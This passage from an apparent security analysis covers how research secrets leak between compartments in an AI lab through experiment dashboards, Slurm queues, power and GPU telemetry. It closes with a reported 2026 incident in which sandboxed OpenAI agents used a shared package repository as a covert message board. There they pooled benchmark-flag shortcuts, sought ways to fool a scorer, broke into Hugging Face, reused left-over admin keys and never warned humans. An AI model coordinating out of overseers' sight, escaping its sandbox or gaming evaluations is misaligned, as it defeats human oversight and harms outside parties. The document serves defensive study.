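The names confirm the method and also show that Kestrel trains at full precision first and starts rounding partway through, a detail missing from the library. An agent that knew only about the four-bit weights might have assumed that the team rounded them after training, a common and simpler approach.

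Nobody tried a `teacher_weight` below 0.3, so the team probably expected the teacher to matter, perhaps because of previous runs. A competitor without that knowledge would have to search a wider range or guess.

The tag then gives the answer: 0.7 and 0.5. Without the tag, the agent could find the same run by sorting the table, a feature that Weights & Biases offers for comparing results. A single winner among twelve runs could be luck, but the other eleven make that less likely. Each row has its lowest loss in the middle column. If `round_start` made no difference and the losses varied only by chance, all four rows would agree on a column about once in 27 sweeps:

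3 × (1/3)⁴ = 1/27

The averages also show how much each choice matters. Moving the start of rounding from 0 to 0.5 lowers the average loss from 2.37 to 2.31, and raising `teacher_weight` from 0.3 to 0.7 lowers it from about 2.39 to 2.31. The runs with higher loss are useful too, because a competitor who has seen the first column won't use computing time to test rounding from the beginning.

Suppose there is also a run tagged "baseline", with ordinary 16-bit weights, no teacher and a loss of 2.30. The best four-bit model's loss was 0.03 lower, with weights that take up a quarter of the memory. That difference comes from single runs and may be chance. But a competitor would mainly want to know that the smaller model is about as good, and the dashboard is decent evidence of that.

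This sweep reveals a method and its result on one screen, whereas estimating heron-3's size took four records from different systems. The agent still doesn't know which teacher kestrel used, what text kestrel trained on or exactly how the software rounds the weights. If the team recorded the teacher's name and the dataset identifier among the settings, the dashboard would show those too.

Renaming the settings `p1` and `p2` would hide most of the method, since a table of numbers between 0 and 1 could be about anything. The team would have to keep a list of what the names mean, and the original names could still appear in the launch command or the terminal text. The team can keep them out of the command by putting the settings in a file. Weights & Biases has switches that stop it from recording terminal text and Git information, and another that replaces the machine's name. But without the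 terminal text, an agent investigating a crashed run loses the error messages.

### Trackers that unauthorised people could read

Correct settings protect a project only if the software enforces them. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-15381 Detail*, a US government record, describes an MLflow flaw that let any logged-in user read traces from an experiment, even without permissions on it. Traces are step-by-step records of what an AI application did, so they could include an agent's questions, its tool calls and the results. An agent with an ordinary account could have read them.

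Another flaw affected servers where administrators had turned on the login. In version 3.9.0 and earlier, people without an account could read the results of some jobs under certain server configurations, according to the *MLflow* entry in OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities. Red Hat's *Bug 2441514 (CVE-2026-2635)* (2026) records that MLflow came with a standard administrator name and password in a configuration file, so anyone who knew them could get past the login on an affected server. The entries show that unauthorised reading was possible, but not that anyone read a laboratory's experiments this way.

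Keys can also leak outside the organization. The security company Wiz searched for exposed passwords and keys from the Forbes AI 50, a list of private AI firms. SecurityWeek reported in November 2025 that 65% of the firms with a presence on GitHub had leaked secrets, and that these included Weights & Biases keys. The percentage covers keys for many services, so it doesn't show how many firms exposed their experiment trackers. TechRepublic's *AI Giants Accidentally Leaking Secrets on GitHub* mentions an unnamed AI company where several leaked Weights & Biases keys gave access to private training data. Wiz found some of the leaked secrets in deleted repositories and developers' forks, so a fork made to keep projects separate can also preserve a forgotten key.

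### What a closed dashboard costs

Research organizations share dashboards because other people's runs are useful. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, gives eligible members access to a shared Weights & Biases organization to make projects visible and help teams collaborate. Weights & Biases tells customers that a record of all the team's experiments means "you never duplicate work".

If kestrel's project is restricted, another group that wants four-bit weights may start rounding at the beginning of training and repeat the four runs in the first column. Failed experiments are especially easy to repeat unknowingly, because people rarely write reports about them and the dashboard may be the only record.

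Baselines also become harder to share. Weights & Biases doesn't let anyone move runs out of a restricted project. Kestrel's 16-bit baseline contains no secret, but to share it the team would have to copy the figures, rerun it or open the whole project. Teams can move runs into a restricted project, so they can avoid the problem by putting harmless baselines in a shared project from the start. An agent that monitors training could use the same project to judge whether a loss curve looks healthy.

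Restricted projects also make outside review awkward, because only members of the parent team can be invited to them. An expert from another team must therefore join the team first, which by default gives the expert access to all its ordinary projects. The laboratory could instead create a separate team for each sensitive project, but Weights & Biases introduced restricted projects partly because customers who did this had too many teams to manage.

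Restricting dashboards could waste computing time if teams unknowingly repeat each other's sweeps. As a rough estimate, a sweep of twelve runs, each using 64 GPUs for ten hours, takes 7,680 GPU-hours. Twenty restricted projects with 50 such sweeps a year would run 1,000 in total. If other teams repeat 5% of them, the laboratory loses 384,000 GPU-hours, or about 44 GPUs running for a year. That is 13% of the computing time in heron-3's single run, and at a repeat rate of 20% it would be 52%. The rate is a guess, and some repeats would happen even with open dashboards, because people don't always look.

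Weights & Biases gives no figures for how much duplicated work its dashboards prevent, and neither Schmidgall and Moor nor Qin and colleagues compared open dashboards with restricted ones. A laboratory could estimate how often it repeats work by searching its tracker for sweeps in different projects with nearly the same settings, but the search program would need access to every restricted project.

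## Job queues on shared clusters, and what remains when names are hidden

Even if the kestrel team restricts its dashboard, its jobs still wait in the same queue as everyone else's, and on many clusters every user can read the scheduler's records of them.

### What Slurm records

Slurm is open-source software that manages the job queue on many research clusters. A researcher or agent submits a script and requests resources, such as 64 GPUs for ten hours, and Slurm starts the job when enough machines are free. Users can list waiting and running jobs with `squeue`. When a job ends, its record stays in an accounting database, which users can search with `sacct`. `sreport` gives totals for each user or project.

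Users have good reasons to read the queue. Someone whose job hasn't started can check whether a few short jobs or a month-long run is ahead of it. They can also ask a colleague to release idle machines, or shrink their request to fit the machines that are free.

The accounting database can matter more than the live queue. According to SchedMD, the company that maintains Slurm, all users can see everything in the database by default, and Slurm never deletes job records unless an administrator sets a time limit. In the heron-3 example, the agent relied on a note from March because the job had since left the queue. If the accounting database had been open, the agent could have looked the job up again in May, so erasing its memory would have achieved little.

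### What every LUMI user can see

LUMI is a European supercomputer in Finland that many research projects share. Its documentation lists what users can see of one another's jobs. The table uses invented entries to show what other users could see of one job from kestrel's sweep.

| What all users can see | Entry for the kestrel job |
|---|---|
| Username and project number | `mlopez`, project 4170 |
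| Job name and state | `distill-4bit-07`, running |
| Machines and time requested, and the exact machines in use | 8 machines for 10 hours, numbers 201–208 |
| Launch command with its arguments | `sbatch train.sh --teacher_weight 0.7 --round_start 0.5` |
| Directories for launching the job and for its terminal output | `/project/kestrel/distill` |

Users can also look up past jobs. They can see the real name behind each username and that person's project numbers, so they can work out who belongs to a project even though its title is hidden. They can't see the contents of the job script, where the program's results are stored or, when a job has a machine to itself, the commands it runs. On shared machines, other users can see each running program and its arguments.

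The launch command reveals the most. The commands for twelve kestrel jobs would show all twelve combinations of the two settings. If the team then started a long run with 0.7 and 0.5, an agent could tell which combination had performed best without seeing any loss values.

LUMI advises users to choose job and directory names carefully, keep private information out of arguments, and move into the data directory only inside the job script. These precautions are free, but they depend on every user and agent remembering them every time. A laboratory could instead build them into its submission tool, which would name each job with a number and read the settings from a private file.

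### Hiding jobs with PrivateData

An administrator can also hide other users' records with a Slurm setting called PrivateData, which Jette (2007), in *NEWS*, introduced in June 2007. In the accounting database, it can hide six kinds of information:

- `jobs`: other users' job records
- `usage`: other users' totals
- `users`: information about other users
- `accounts`: details of accounts, the groups to which Slurm charges computing time
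- `reservations`: machines that someone has set aside in advance
- `events`: changes such as a machine going down

Administrators can still see everything, and a coordinator, a user who manages an account, can still see its jobs.

HPC Wiki's *Cluster Data Privacy (Admin Guide)* recommends starting with all of these except `reservations`. Other users could then still see that someone had reserved 512 machines from 1 March.

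PrivateData is easy to set incompletely because the queue and the accounting database have separate configuration files. *Is there bug in PrivateData=jobs option of slurmdbd?* (taleintervenor, 2021), a post on Slurm's mailing list, describes a cluster that had the setting only in the main file, so ordinary users could still look up everyone's jobs with `sacct`. *PrivateData* (kmorimoto, 2025) reports that on another cluster `sacct` hid other users' jobs but `sreport` still listed every user's totals. An administrator should therefore log in with an ordinary account and try `squeue`, `sacct` and `sreport`.

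Slurm's PrivateData setting hides users' jobs from one another, but it doesn't separate projects run by the same user. A researcher can't see a teammate's jobs without being a coordinator of their shared account. But an agent that submits jobs for five projects under one username can see all of those jobs, because Slurm treats them as the agent's own. A laboratory that wants to keep the projects separate would have to give the agent a different username for each.

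IBM's *Setting job information access control* describes settings for its LSF scheduler that hide jobs from other users. Another setting controls whether the administrators of a user group, queue or cluster can see the details of its jobs. Giving each project its own user group would come closer to putting it in a separate compartment.

### The load problem at EDF

Slurm's PrivateData setting adds work for the central controller, which has to check whether a user may see each job before it answers a request. Hamel (2018), in *Mitigate excessive CPU usage during "squeue -u" with privatedata*, reported that these checks had overloaded a controller at the French electricity company EDF. Some users had scripts that queried the queue dozens of times a second. For each request, the controller went through thousands of other people's jobs and checked whether the user had special rights to see them.

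Hamel reproduced the problem with 2,000 jobs from one user and about 100 simultaneous requests from another. That meant some 200,000 permission checks on jobs the second user hadn't asked about. In a test, the controller spent about 80% of its processor time going through the lists of rights.

The controller was making the slow check before a quick check of whether the job belonged to the user named in the request. Hamel's patch reversed the order. SchedMD accepted it five days later, in April 2018, and included the fix in versions 17.11.6 and 18.08.

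But the patch helps only when a request names a user. An agent that asks for the whole queue still makes the controller check every job, although later versions may do this faster. A laboratory with thousands of agents could produce far more requests than a few careless scripts. The laboratory could reduce the load with a tool that fetches the queue once a minute and answers agents from that copy, but the tool would have to show each agent only the jobs it is allowed to see.

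### How hiding jobs broke a monitoring site in Aachen

On 23 February 2024, RWTH Aachen IT Center's *HPC Slurm privacy mode has been enabled* (2024) announced that users of the university's cluster could no longer see one another's jobs or usage, or any reservations they couldn't use themselves. Within two weeks, Alvaro (2024) reported in *HPC Slurm privacy mode has been disabled* that the setting was temporarily off because it was incompatible with the cluster's performance-monitoring site. The post doesn't explain the incompatibility or give a date for turning the setting back on.

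The site may have lost access to job records it needed. *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) describes LLview, a monitoring tool that combines Slurm's job data with measurements from the machines. A tool like this can't match a measurement to a job that its account is no longer allowed to see.

A laboratory could give the monitoring account full access, but the site would then have to check what each visitor may see. Otherwise the site would become another confused deputy, like a code assistant that searches the whole repository for every user.

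Monitoring also saves computing time. The German study reports that some centres automatically notify users about faulty jobs, while many still find such jobs by looking through the data. A forgotten job that holds 64 GPUs for a 60-hour weekend wastes 3,840 GPU-hours, half of what kestrel's entire sweep used.

### User separation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, hides much more than the queue. Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024), in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, describe a cluster on which each user seems to be alone. They combine these measures:

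- **Running programs.** Linux normally lets users list everyone's programs with their arguments. A setting called `hidepid=2` hides other people's. Selected support staff can bypass it when they need to find out who is overloading a machine.
- **Job records.** PrivateData hides other users' jobs and usage.
- **Whole machines.** Slurm assigns each machine to one user at a time. That user's jobs can share it, but nobody else's can, and users can log in only to compute machines where they have a job running.
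- **Files.** Users can share files only through approved project groups, and a leader of each group decides who joins. Changes to the Linux kernel prevent users from making a file readable by everyone, even on purpose.
- **Network connections.** When one program tries to connect to another, a firewall checks who is running each of them. It allows the connection if the user is the same or if the two users share an approved group.
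- **Web applications.** Users reach notebooks and dashboards through a portal that requires a login and applies the firewall's rules.
- **GPUs.** Users can see only the GPUs that the scheduler has assigned to them. The scheduler clears a GPU's memory after each job, because the GPU doesn't do this itself.
- **Containers.** These are packaged software environments, and all the other restrictions apply inside them.

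Someone discovered a Slurm flaw that exposed an authentication key on the command line. *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, 2024), a set of slides on the same system, reports that the setting that hides programs had already closed that leak.

Prout and colleagues argue that such measures need not slow a cluster down. They contrast these measures with the Spectre and Meltdown patches, which addressed processor flaws but reduced performance by 15 to 40%. Their firewall checks only new connections, so data can flow freely once a connection is open. But they don't report measurements of how the full set affects speed or how many machines stay idle.

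Prout and colleagues point out that giving every job its own machine wastes capacity when someone runs many small jobs, and that assigning whole machines to users instead avoids this. How much capacity sits idle under that policy depends on how many users submit the jobs. If one user runs 100 single-GPU jobs on machines with eight GPUs, the jobs occupy 13 machines and leave four GPUs idle. If 100 users run one such job each, they occupy 100 machines and leave 700 GPUs idle. Giving an agent a separate username for each project would therefore leave more GPUs idle.

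In return, a job that uses too much memory and crashes its machine can't stop anyone else's work. Prout and colleagues also say that users no longer have to search through irrelevant jobs. This helps users find their own jobs, but not work out why a job hasn't started. Some users also find the approved groups bureaucratic.

A few leaks remain, including file names in shared temporary folders and some direct connections over the cluster's fast network. A file called `kestrel_teacher_cache` on a login machine could still reveal the method.

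### What free machines and waiting times reveal

Even if a cluster hides every job, users can tell when machines are in use. Suppose a cluster has 1,024 machines with eight GPUs each. An agent looking for free machines finds 600 on 28 February and 88 on 1 March, and the number rises by 512 on 31 March. Someone probably used 4,096 GPUs for 30 days. This is all the scheduler contributed to the estimate of heron-3's size.

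The agent can't be certain that this was a single job, because eight jobs with 64 machines each would leave the same number free. But if all 512 machines became busy in the same minute and later became free together, again within a minute, one large job is more likely.

If the scheduler estimates starting times, an agent can still work out how many machines are free when that number is hidden. It can ask whether a job with 512 machines could start now, then try 256 or 768 depending on the answer. Each answer halves the range, so about ten questions are enough for a cluster of 1,024 machines. The laboratory could limit the number of questions or give only rough answers, such as "within an hour" or "tomorrow". Most users would lose little, but an agent trying to fit a job into a short gap would have less precise information to plan with.

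An agent could also submit test jobs and measure how long they wait. That is slower and leaves records that an administrator can find.

### Power use

Power measurements can show the same changes. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) adds up the power of the 448 GPUs in MIT's TX-Gaia cluster from March to September 2021. The total averaged 31.2 kilowatts, and its highest one-minute value was 66.1 kilowatts. The largest change within five minutes was 28.3 kilowatts. If a busy GPU drew 200 watts more than an idle one, about 140 GPUs must have started or stopped work in that time.

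Long jobs are the easiest to spot. Those that lasted more than a day used 70% of TX-Gaia's GPU time, and each one changed the total power draw for as long as it ran. A job like heron-3 would stand out even more, because its 4,096 GPUs would add about 2.5 megawatts. That assumes each GPU on newer hardware draws an extra 600 watts. Small jobs would be much harder to distinguish.

Few researchers need to see a building's power use, so a laboratory can restrict those readings to the staff who run the building. An agent that manages cooling or schedules jobs around electricity prices would still need the readings.

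### Identifying a network from its GPU measurements

Telemetry from individual GPUs contains more detail than the total power. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested whether this telemetry was enough to identify the neural network that a job was training. They ran 3,430 jobs on TX-Gaia with 26 known networks, including image classifiers, language models and networks for molecules. Many jobs used several GPUs, so this produced more than 17,000 recordings.

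Each recording covered about 60 seconds, with 540 readings from each of seven sensors. The sensors measured GPU and memory utilization, free and used memory, two temperatures and power. None of them recorded code, data or names.

The most accurate method first reduced each recording to 28 numbers. If the recording is a table M with 540 rows and 7 columns, and each sensor's values are on a common scale, then

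MᵀM

is a 7 × 7 table that shows how much each sensor varies and how closely each pair of sensors varies together. The table is symmetric, so it contains only 7 × 8 / 2 = 28 different values. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, then chose one of the 26 networks.

It identified the network correctly in 93.02% of the test recordings from the middle of a job. Always guessing the most common network would have been right for about 7% of the jobs. For the first minute of a job, the best method was right only 83.17% of the time, probably because loading data looks similar for every network.

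The reported accuracy may be too high. Tang and colleagues used about 80% of the recordings for training and the rest for testing, but they don't say whether they kept all recordings from one job together. If they didn't, the classifier may have been trained on one GPU from a job and tested on another GPU from the same job. It could also only label recordings with the names of networks in its training data, so it would have given a new design, the kind laboratories guard most closely, the name of an old one.

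*Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) still ranks the MIT data among the most detailed open records of datacenter work. Newer studies sort GPU work into broader categories. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, using standard readings taken once a second on nine GPU models. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used only the power drawn by one Nvidia H200 to separate training, use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from the classifier's training data.

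In a laboratory where most large jobs train models, knowing that a particular job does so reveals little. Recognising that two unnamed jobs belong to the same project would be more useful, but none of these experiments tested that. A laboratory can easily prevent users from making such links by showing them telemetry only for their own jobs, although the monitoring system still has to read everything, as it does in Aachen.

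### What a job log without names reveals

A real job log shows how much of a laboratory's work an outsider could follow from the sizes and times of its jobs. In *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, Hu and colleagues (2024) published records from Acme, a datacenter at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The records cover March to August 2023 and two clusters, Seren and Kalos, with 4,704 GPUs in total. The laboratory used the clusters to develop language models with 7 billion to more than 123 billion parameters.

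Hu and colleagues classified the jobs partly by their names and the division that ran them. On Kalos, however, the number of GPUs would often have been enough to identify a job's type. In the table, "pretraining" means the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

| Type of job | GPUs per job | Share of GPU jobs | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Often more than 100 | 3.2% | 94.0% |
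| Evaluation | Usually fewer than 4 | 92.9% | 0.8% |
| Debugging and other | Varies widely | 3.9% | 5.2% |

An agent that sorted Kalos's roughly 20,000 GPU jobs by size would find nearly all the computing in about 640 of them. It would make a few mistakes, because some debugging jobs also request many GPUs.

Fewer than 5% of the jobs in the log lasted more than a day, but one training run can appear as several jobs, because a hardware fault or a sudden rise in the loss may force a restart. Even with names hidden, an agent could link these jobs by looking for one that starts soon after another of the same size ends. For example, three 1,024-GPU jobs that last 9, 4 and 12 days, with gaps of a few minutes, are probably one run of about 25 days.

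Laboratories test a model regularly during pretraining, and at Acme these small evaluation jobs usually arrived in batches. An agent could use the batches to estimate how often the team saves a version worth testing. If the large job ended and medium-sized jobs followed, the team might have moved on to fine-tuning, which adapts the model to particular uses. A competitor might then guess that a release was approaching.

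Waiting times at Acme also reflected the laboratory's priorities. Evaluation jobs waited longest even though they were the smallest and shortest, because the laboratory reserved most of its machines for pretraining. On a similar cluster, a long wait for a single GPU would suggest that the remaining machines were busy or reserved.

All of this concerns the size and timing of the work and doesn't reveal a technique, so it isn't an algorithmic insight by RAND's definition. In kestrel's case, the agent would see twelve jobs that each used 64 GPUs for ten hours, followed by a longer one. It could guess that the team had finished a search, but not which settings the team had varied or which values had worked best. To learn that, it would have to match the dates to another record, such as a change in the shared library.

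### Which records to hide

The most revealing fields are also the cheapest to hide, because people on other projects rarely need them.

| Record | Who needs it | Cost of hiding it from other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Job name, launch command and directories | The job's own team and support staff | Very small |
| User and project | Colleagues who want to ask for machines, and support staff | Requests have to go through support staff |
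| GPU telemetry | The job's own team and the monitoring system | Small, if the monitoring site filters by user |
| Size and running time of each job | People planning when to submit | They have to rely on the scheduler's estimates |
| Old job records | Staff who plan capacity or charge for usage | Small, if those staff keep access |
| Free machines and waiting times | Everyone who submits jobs | Large, because people and agents can no longer plan |

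SchedMD's sample configuration deletes individual job records after 12 months and usage totals after 24. A laboratory could delete job records sooner and still keep the totals for planning. HPC Wiki describes how to combine deletion with archiving, and the laboratory could limit access to the archive to staff who need it.

Most agents can start a job without seeing the queue itself. They need to know only when the job could start and whether a smaller request would start sooner. A tool that gives only those two answers would hide names, commands and old jobs from the agent, but the agent could still estimate how busy the cluster is.

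### What separate clusters would cost

A laboratory could hide even that by giving each project its own machines, but it would then have to buy more of them, because one project could no longer use the machines that another didn't need that week.

Suppose ten projects each need an average of μ = 400 GPUs, and each project's weekly demand varies independently with a standard deviation of σ = 200. Assume also that demand follows a normal distribution and that the laboratory buys enough GPUs to meet it in about 98% of weeks, which takes two standard deviations above the average. For k projects, the required numbers are:

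shared cluster: kμ + 2σ√k = 4,000 + 1,265 = 5,265 GPUs

separate clusters: k(μ + 2σ) = 10 × 800 = 8,000 GPUs

The square root appears because a busy week in one project often coincides with a quiet week in another. Separate clusters would need about 2,735 more GPUs than a shared one, an increase of 52%. On average, half of their 8,000 GPUs would be idle, compared with 24% in the shared cluster. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the extra hardware would cost about $48 million a year.

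The result depends most on the assumption that the projects' demand for GPUs varies independently. If all ten needed extra machines in the same weeks, for instance before a major release, the shared cluster would also need 8,000 GPUs, and splitting it by project would require no extra hardware. Real projects probably fall between these two cases. A shared cluster can also waste capacity. According to Hu and colleagues, around 30% of Acme's GPUs were idle.

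Separating only two of the ten projects would be much cheaper. Those two would need 1,600 GPUs and the other eight about 4,331. The total is 666 more than the fully shared cluster needs, which would cost about $12 million a year. But a project with 800 GPUs of its own can't run a job like heron-3. The laboratory would have to buy a cluster large enough for its largest secret run or let that run use the shared one, where everyone would notice that the machines were unavailable.

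As a compromise, the laboratory could give kestrel a permanent reservation on the shared cluster, but this would hide kestrel's activity only if the GPUs it wasn't using stayed idle. If kestrel always holds 800 GPUs, the number of free machines stays the same whether or not its team is working. The laboratory would naturally want to lend the unused GPUs to low-priority jobs, as Acme's scheduler does with spare capacity, but then an agent whose small job suddenly started sooner could infer that kestrel had stopped work.

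## Isolated agents that pooled findings through a shared service

Agents can also exchange information through a service that nobody set up to record research. OpenAI meant each of its agents to work alone, but in July 2026 they left one another messages and files in a package repository, an internal service that supplies software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the exchange from the messages and the agents' transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which also studies AI safety. The investigation and OpenAI's own technical report were both published on 26 August.

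### How a package repository became a message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the others. Most of the agents that later exchanged messages ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

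OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog, so that sandboxed agents could install the software they needed without contacting public sites. The agents all used the same copy, and Artifactory doesn't keep its users' activity separate. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents could notice what others were installing before any of them had written a message, and the minimal permissions for installing packages were also enough to leave messages.

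The practice had started in training two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents discovered such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI found that the agents had done this with a login it had given them and hadn't needed to exploit a security flaw.

The main board opened late on 8 July, when an agent asked for help with a task that it couldn't solve in the intended way. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them also took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the benchmark was scored.

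Agents mostly discussed tasks they were stuck on. OpenAI counted 198 tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board. Research agents get stuck too, and another project's agent may have the answer.

### What the agents pooled

Wijk and colleagues sorted the entries from 7 to 13 July by patterns in their wording, so the numbers are approximate. They couldn't classify about 75,000 further entries, most of which are probably fragments of files.

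| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as claiming a job or asking others to wait | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |

The files included program code, and agents also posted passwords and access keys. Within an hour of the board's opening, one agent suggested that the benchmark produced its flags with a formula that anyone could reproduce from public information. Another agent, which had retrieved the real flag for its own task, confirmed that it matched the formula's result. The agents on the board could then work out the flag for any task.

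The agents didn't think they could use it, however. They had concluded from the benchmark's published paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI used no such scorer, but new agents picked up the mistake from the board together with the formula, and hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

The agents also pooled observations about OpenAI's machines. On 9 July, one agent reported that its container had crashed and restarted. Others suspected that it had run out of memory, but dropped that explanation after enough agents reported restarts without heavy memory use. Agents then wrote programs that logged the time of each restart to the board. Wijk and colleagues think the logs eventually revealed a minor detail of how the restarts worked, but didn't have time to confirm it.

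OpenAI removed details about the restarts from the published report to protect its intellectual property. It also removed the sizes of the agents' computing budgets. None of this is an algorithmic insight by RAND's definition. But while pursuing only a benchmark score, the agents had collected facts about OpenAI's systems that the company didn't want outsiders to know.

In the heron-3 example, the agent could combine the four figures only because it happened to come across them in its ordinary work. An agent with a message board can instead ask other agents for a missing piece. While it was active, one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinating agent.

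### How findings outlived single runs

The coordinating agent joined about ten hours after the board opened, with the same task as the agent that had started the board and a much larger budget. It asked for the earlier agent's notes and received a file of findings and unfinished projects. After reading the file, it decided not to re-inspect some source code because the earlier agent had already done so.

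A restart returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages in the repository, so the board also preserved information the agent had lost. Wijk and colleagues found one agent reasoning about messages it had evidently written but didn't remember sending. Other agents seem to have begun saving copies of their notes on the board in case of a restart.

An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't observe how the benchmark scores it. Several agents left behind programs that reported to the board during scoring, and one report contained the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. The agent that left that program had already stopped, so it couldn't have kept this information in its own memory.

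On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the repository. OpenAI reports that the later agents used them to regain administrator access. The two groups shared no memory and may never have run at the same time.

OpenAI had also erased the messages on 6 July by replacing the repository with an empty one, but agents were exchanging notes again less than three days later. The research model had trained during the weeks when the earlier board existed. In rare cases, its training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels, and OpenAI thinks this made them more likely to think of doing so in July.

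### How the exchange came to light

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this activity before July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run where agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic made the repository unavailable, and responders then found that someone had gained administrator access to it.

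Even then, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't realise that the board existed or understand why the messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

On 19 July, eleven days after the July board started running, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. Hugging Face had announced its break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the activity to the break-in on 20 July. OpenAI first described the board publicly on 5 August at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

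OpenAI noticed each time because of a side effect, such as an overloaded server or odd account activity. Agents that only swapped a few research findings a day would cause neither, so an exchange between two compartments could last much longer.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made its first repairs on 5 and 6 July, withdrawing the shared login from new research jobs and restricting the requests that agents could make. The agents still had a common repository, and they found another way to write in it. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. It later removed Artifactory from the environment where research agents run.

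For the longer term, OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk agents can still reach. It has also extended automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to more of its training and evaluation work. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If on-call staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but that is its own estimate, made with hindsight.

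New rules on when staff must escalate a problem will cover unauthorized coordination between agents or between runs. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack*, reports that OpenAI also plans to train models to distrust instructions that other agents send outside approved channels. That could make agents less willing to take orders from a message board, but an agent that refuses an order can still use a fact from the same message.

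OpenAI is still reviewing what its agents did. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reported on 2 October that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data and still considered the Hugging Face incident the most severe it had found.

OpenAI gives no figure for the cost of working without the shared repository. A laboratory could fill a repository with approved packages in advance and give agents read-only access, but an agent that needed anything else would have to wait for approval. It could also give each project its own repository, in line with RAND's call to remove shared resources between compartments. Twenty copies of a 5-terabyte repository would need 100 terabytes, which is little storage for a large laboratory. Most of the cost would be staff time, because someone would have to update all 20 repositories when a package has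 a security flaw.

### Why separate memories aren't enough

The agents in the July run acquired a common store because they could all write to one service and read what others had written there. Their memories would have looked properly separated to an administrator who inspected them before the run, since each agent had its own context and task, and no memory software brought up another agent's notes. Agents on different projects could also create a common store through a bug tracker, a log of software builds or a shared temporary folder.

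Suppose kestrel's agent has a training run that fails as soon as the software begins rounding the weights. It leaves a note in a shared repository asking whether anyone else has seen the loss jump at `round_start` 0.5. Even if nobody replies, anyone who reads the note learns when kestrel starts rounding. More than a quarter of the July messages were questions or requests.

Such notes carry no list of permitted readers, so a check like Liu's, which admits a stored record only if everyone present may see it, can't protect them. The July agents also couldn't be sure who had written a message. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posed as another, some began signing messages cryptographically, but only 19 agents published the keys needed to check the signatures. A signature also wouldn't show which project a finding belonged to.

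A laboratory therefore has to divide the agents' memories and also look for services that agents from different projects can write to and read from. It doesn't need to isolate every agent from every other, since two kestrel agents can safely share a repository that agents from other projects can't open.

### Differences from research on separate projects

Like the AgentRxiv groups, the agents on the board all had the same goal, and some had identical tasks, so one agent's discovery was more useful to the others than it would usually be to another project. The agents also weren't divided into project compartments, and they were trying to get a better score, not research secrets. The incident provides no direct evidence that agents would pass an algorithmic insight to another project.

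The agents shared freely, though, often sending messages that couldn't help with their own task. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered warning a human about what was going on, and none of those agents did. An agent that has a project's secrets in its context might be more careful, especially if its instructions name them, but nobody tested that here.

OpenAI had also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate. In a later test, the instructions and software from its public products made a model more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. That result is weak evidence that the same measures would prevent harmless-looking notes, since the agents in May wrote theirs without breaking into anything.

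The outside investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI said were unredacted, and a copy of the main board. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their published report, but they state that, apart from what they note in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small passages that agents had falsified.

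The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They caught these agents making mistakes. The investigators could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent, which makes their estimate of who took part more reliable than their account of the participants' motives. Their investigation didn't cover the boards in May or the events of 19 July, so the evidence for those comes only from OpenAI.

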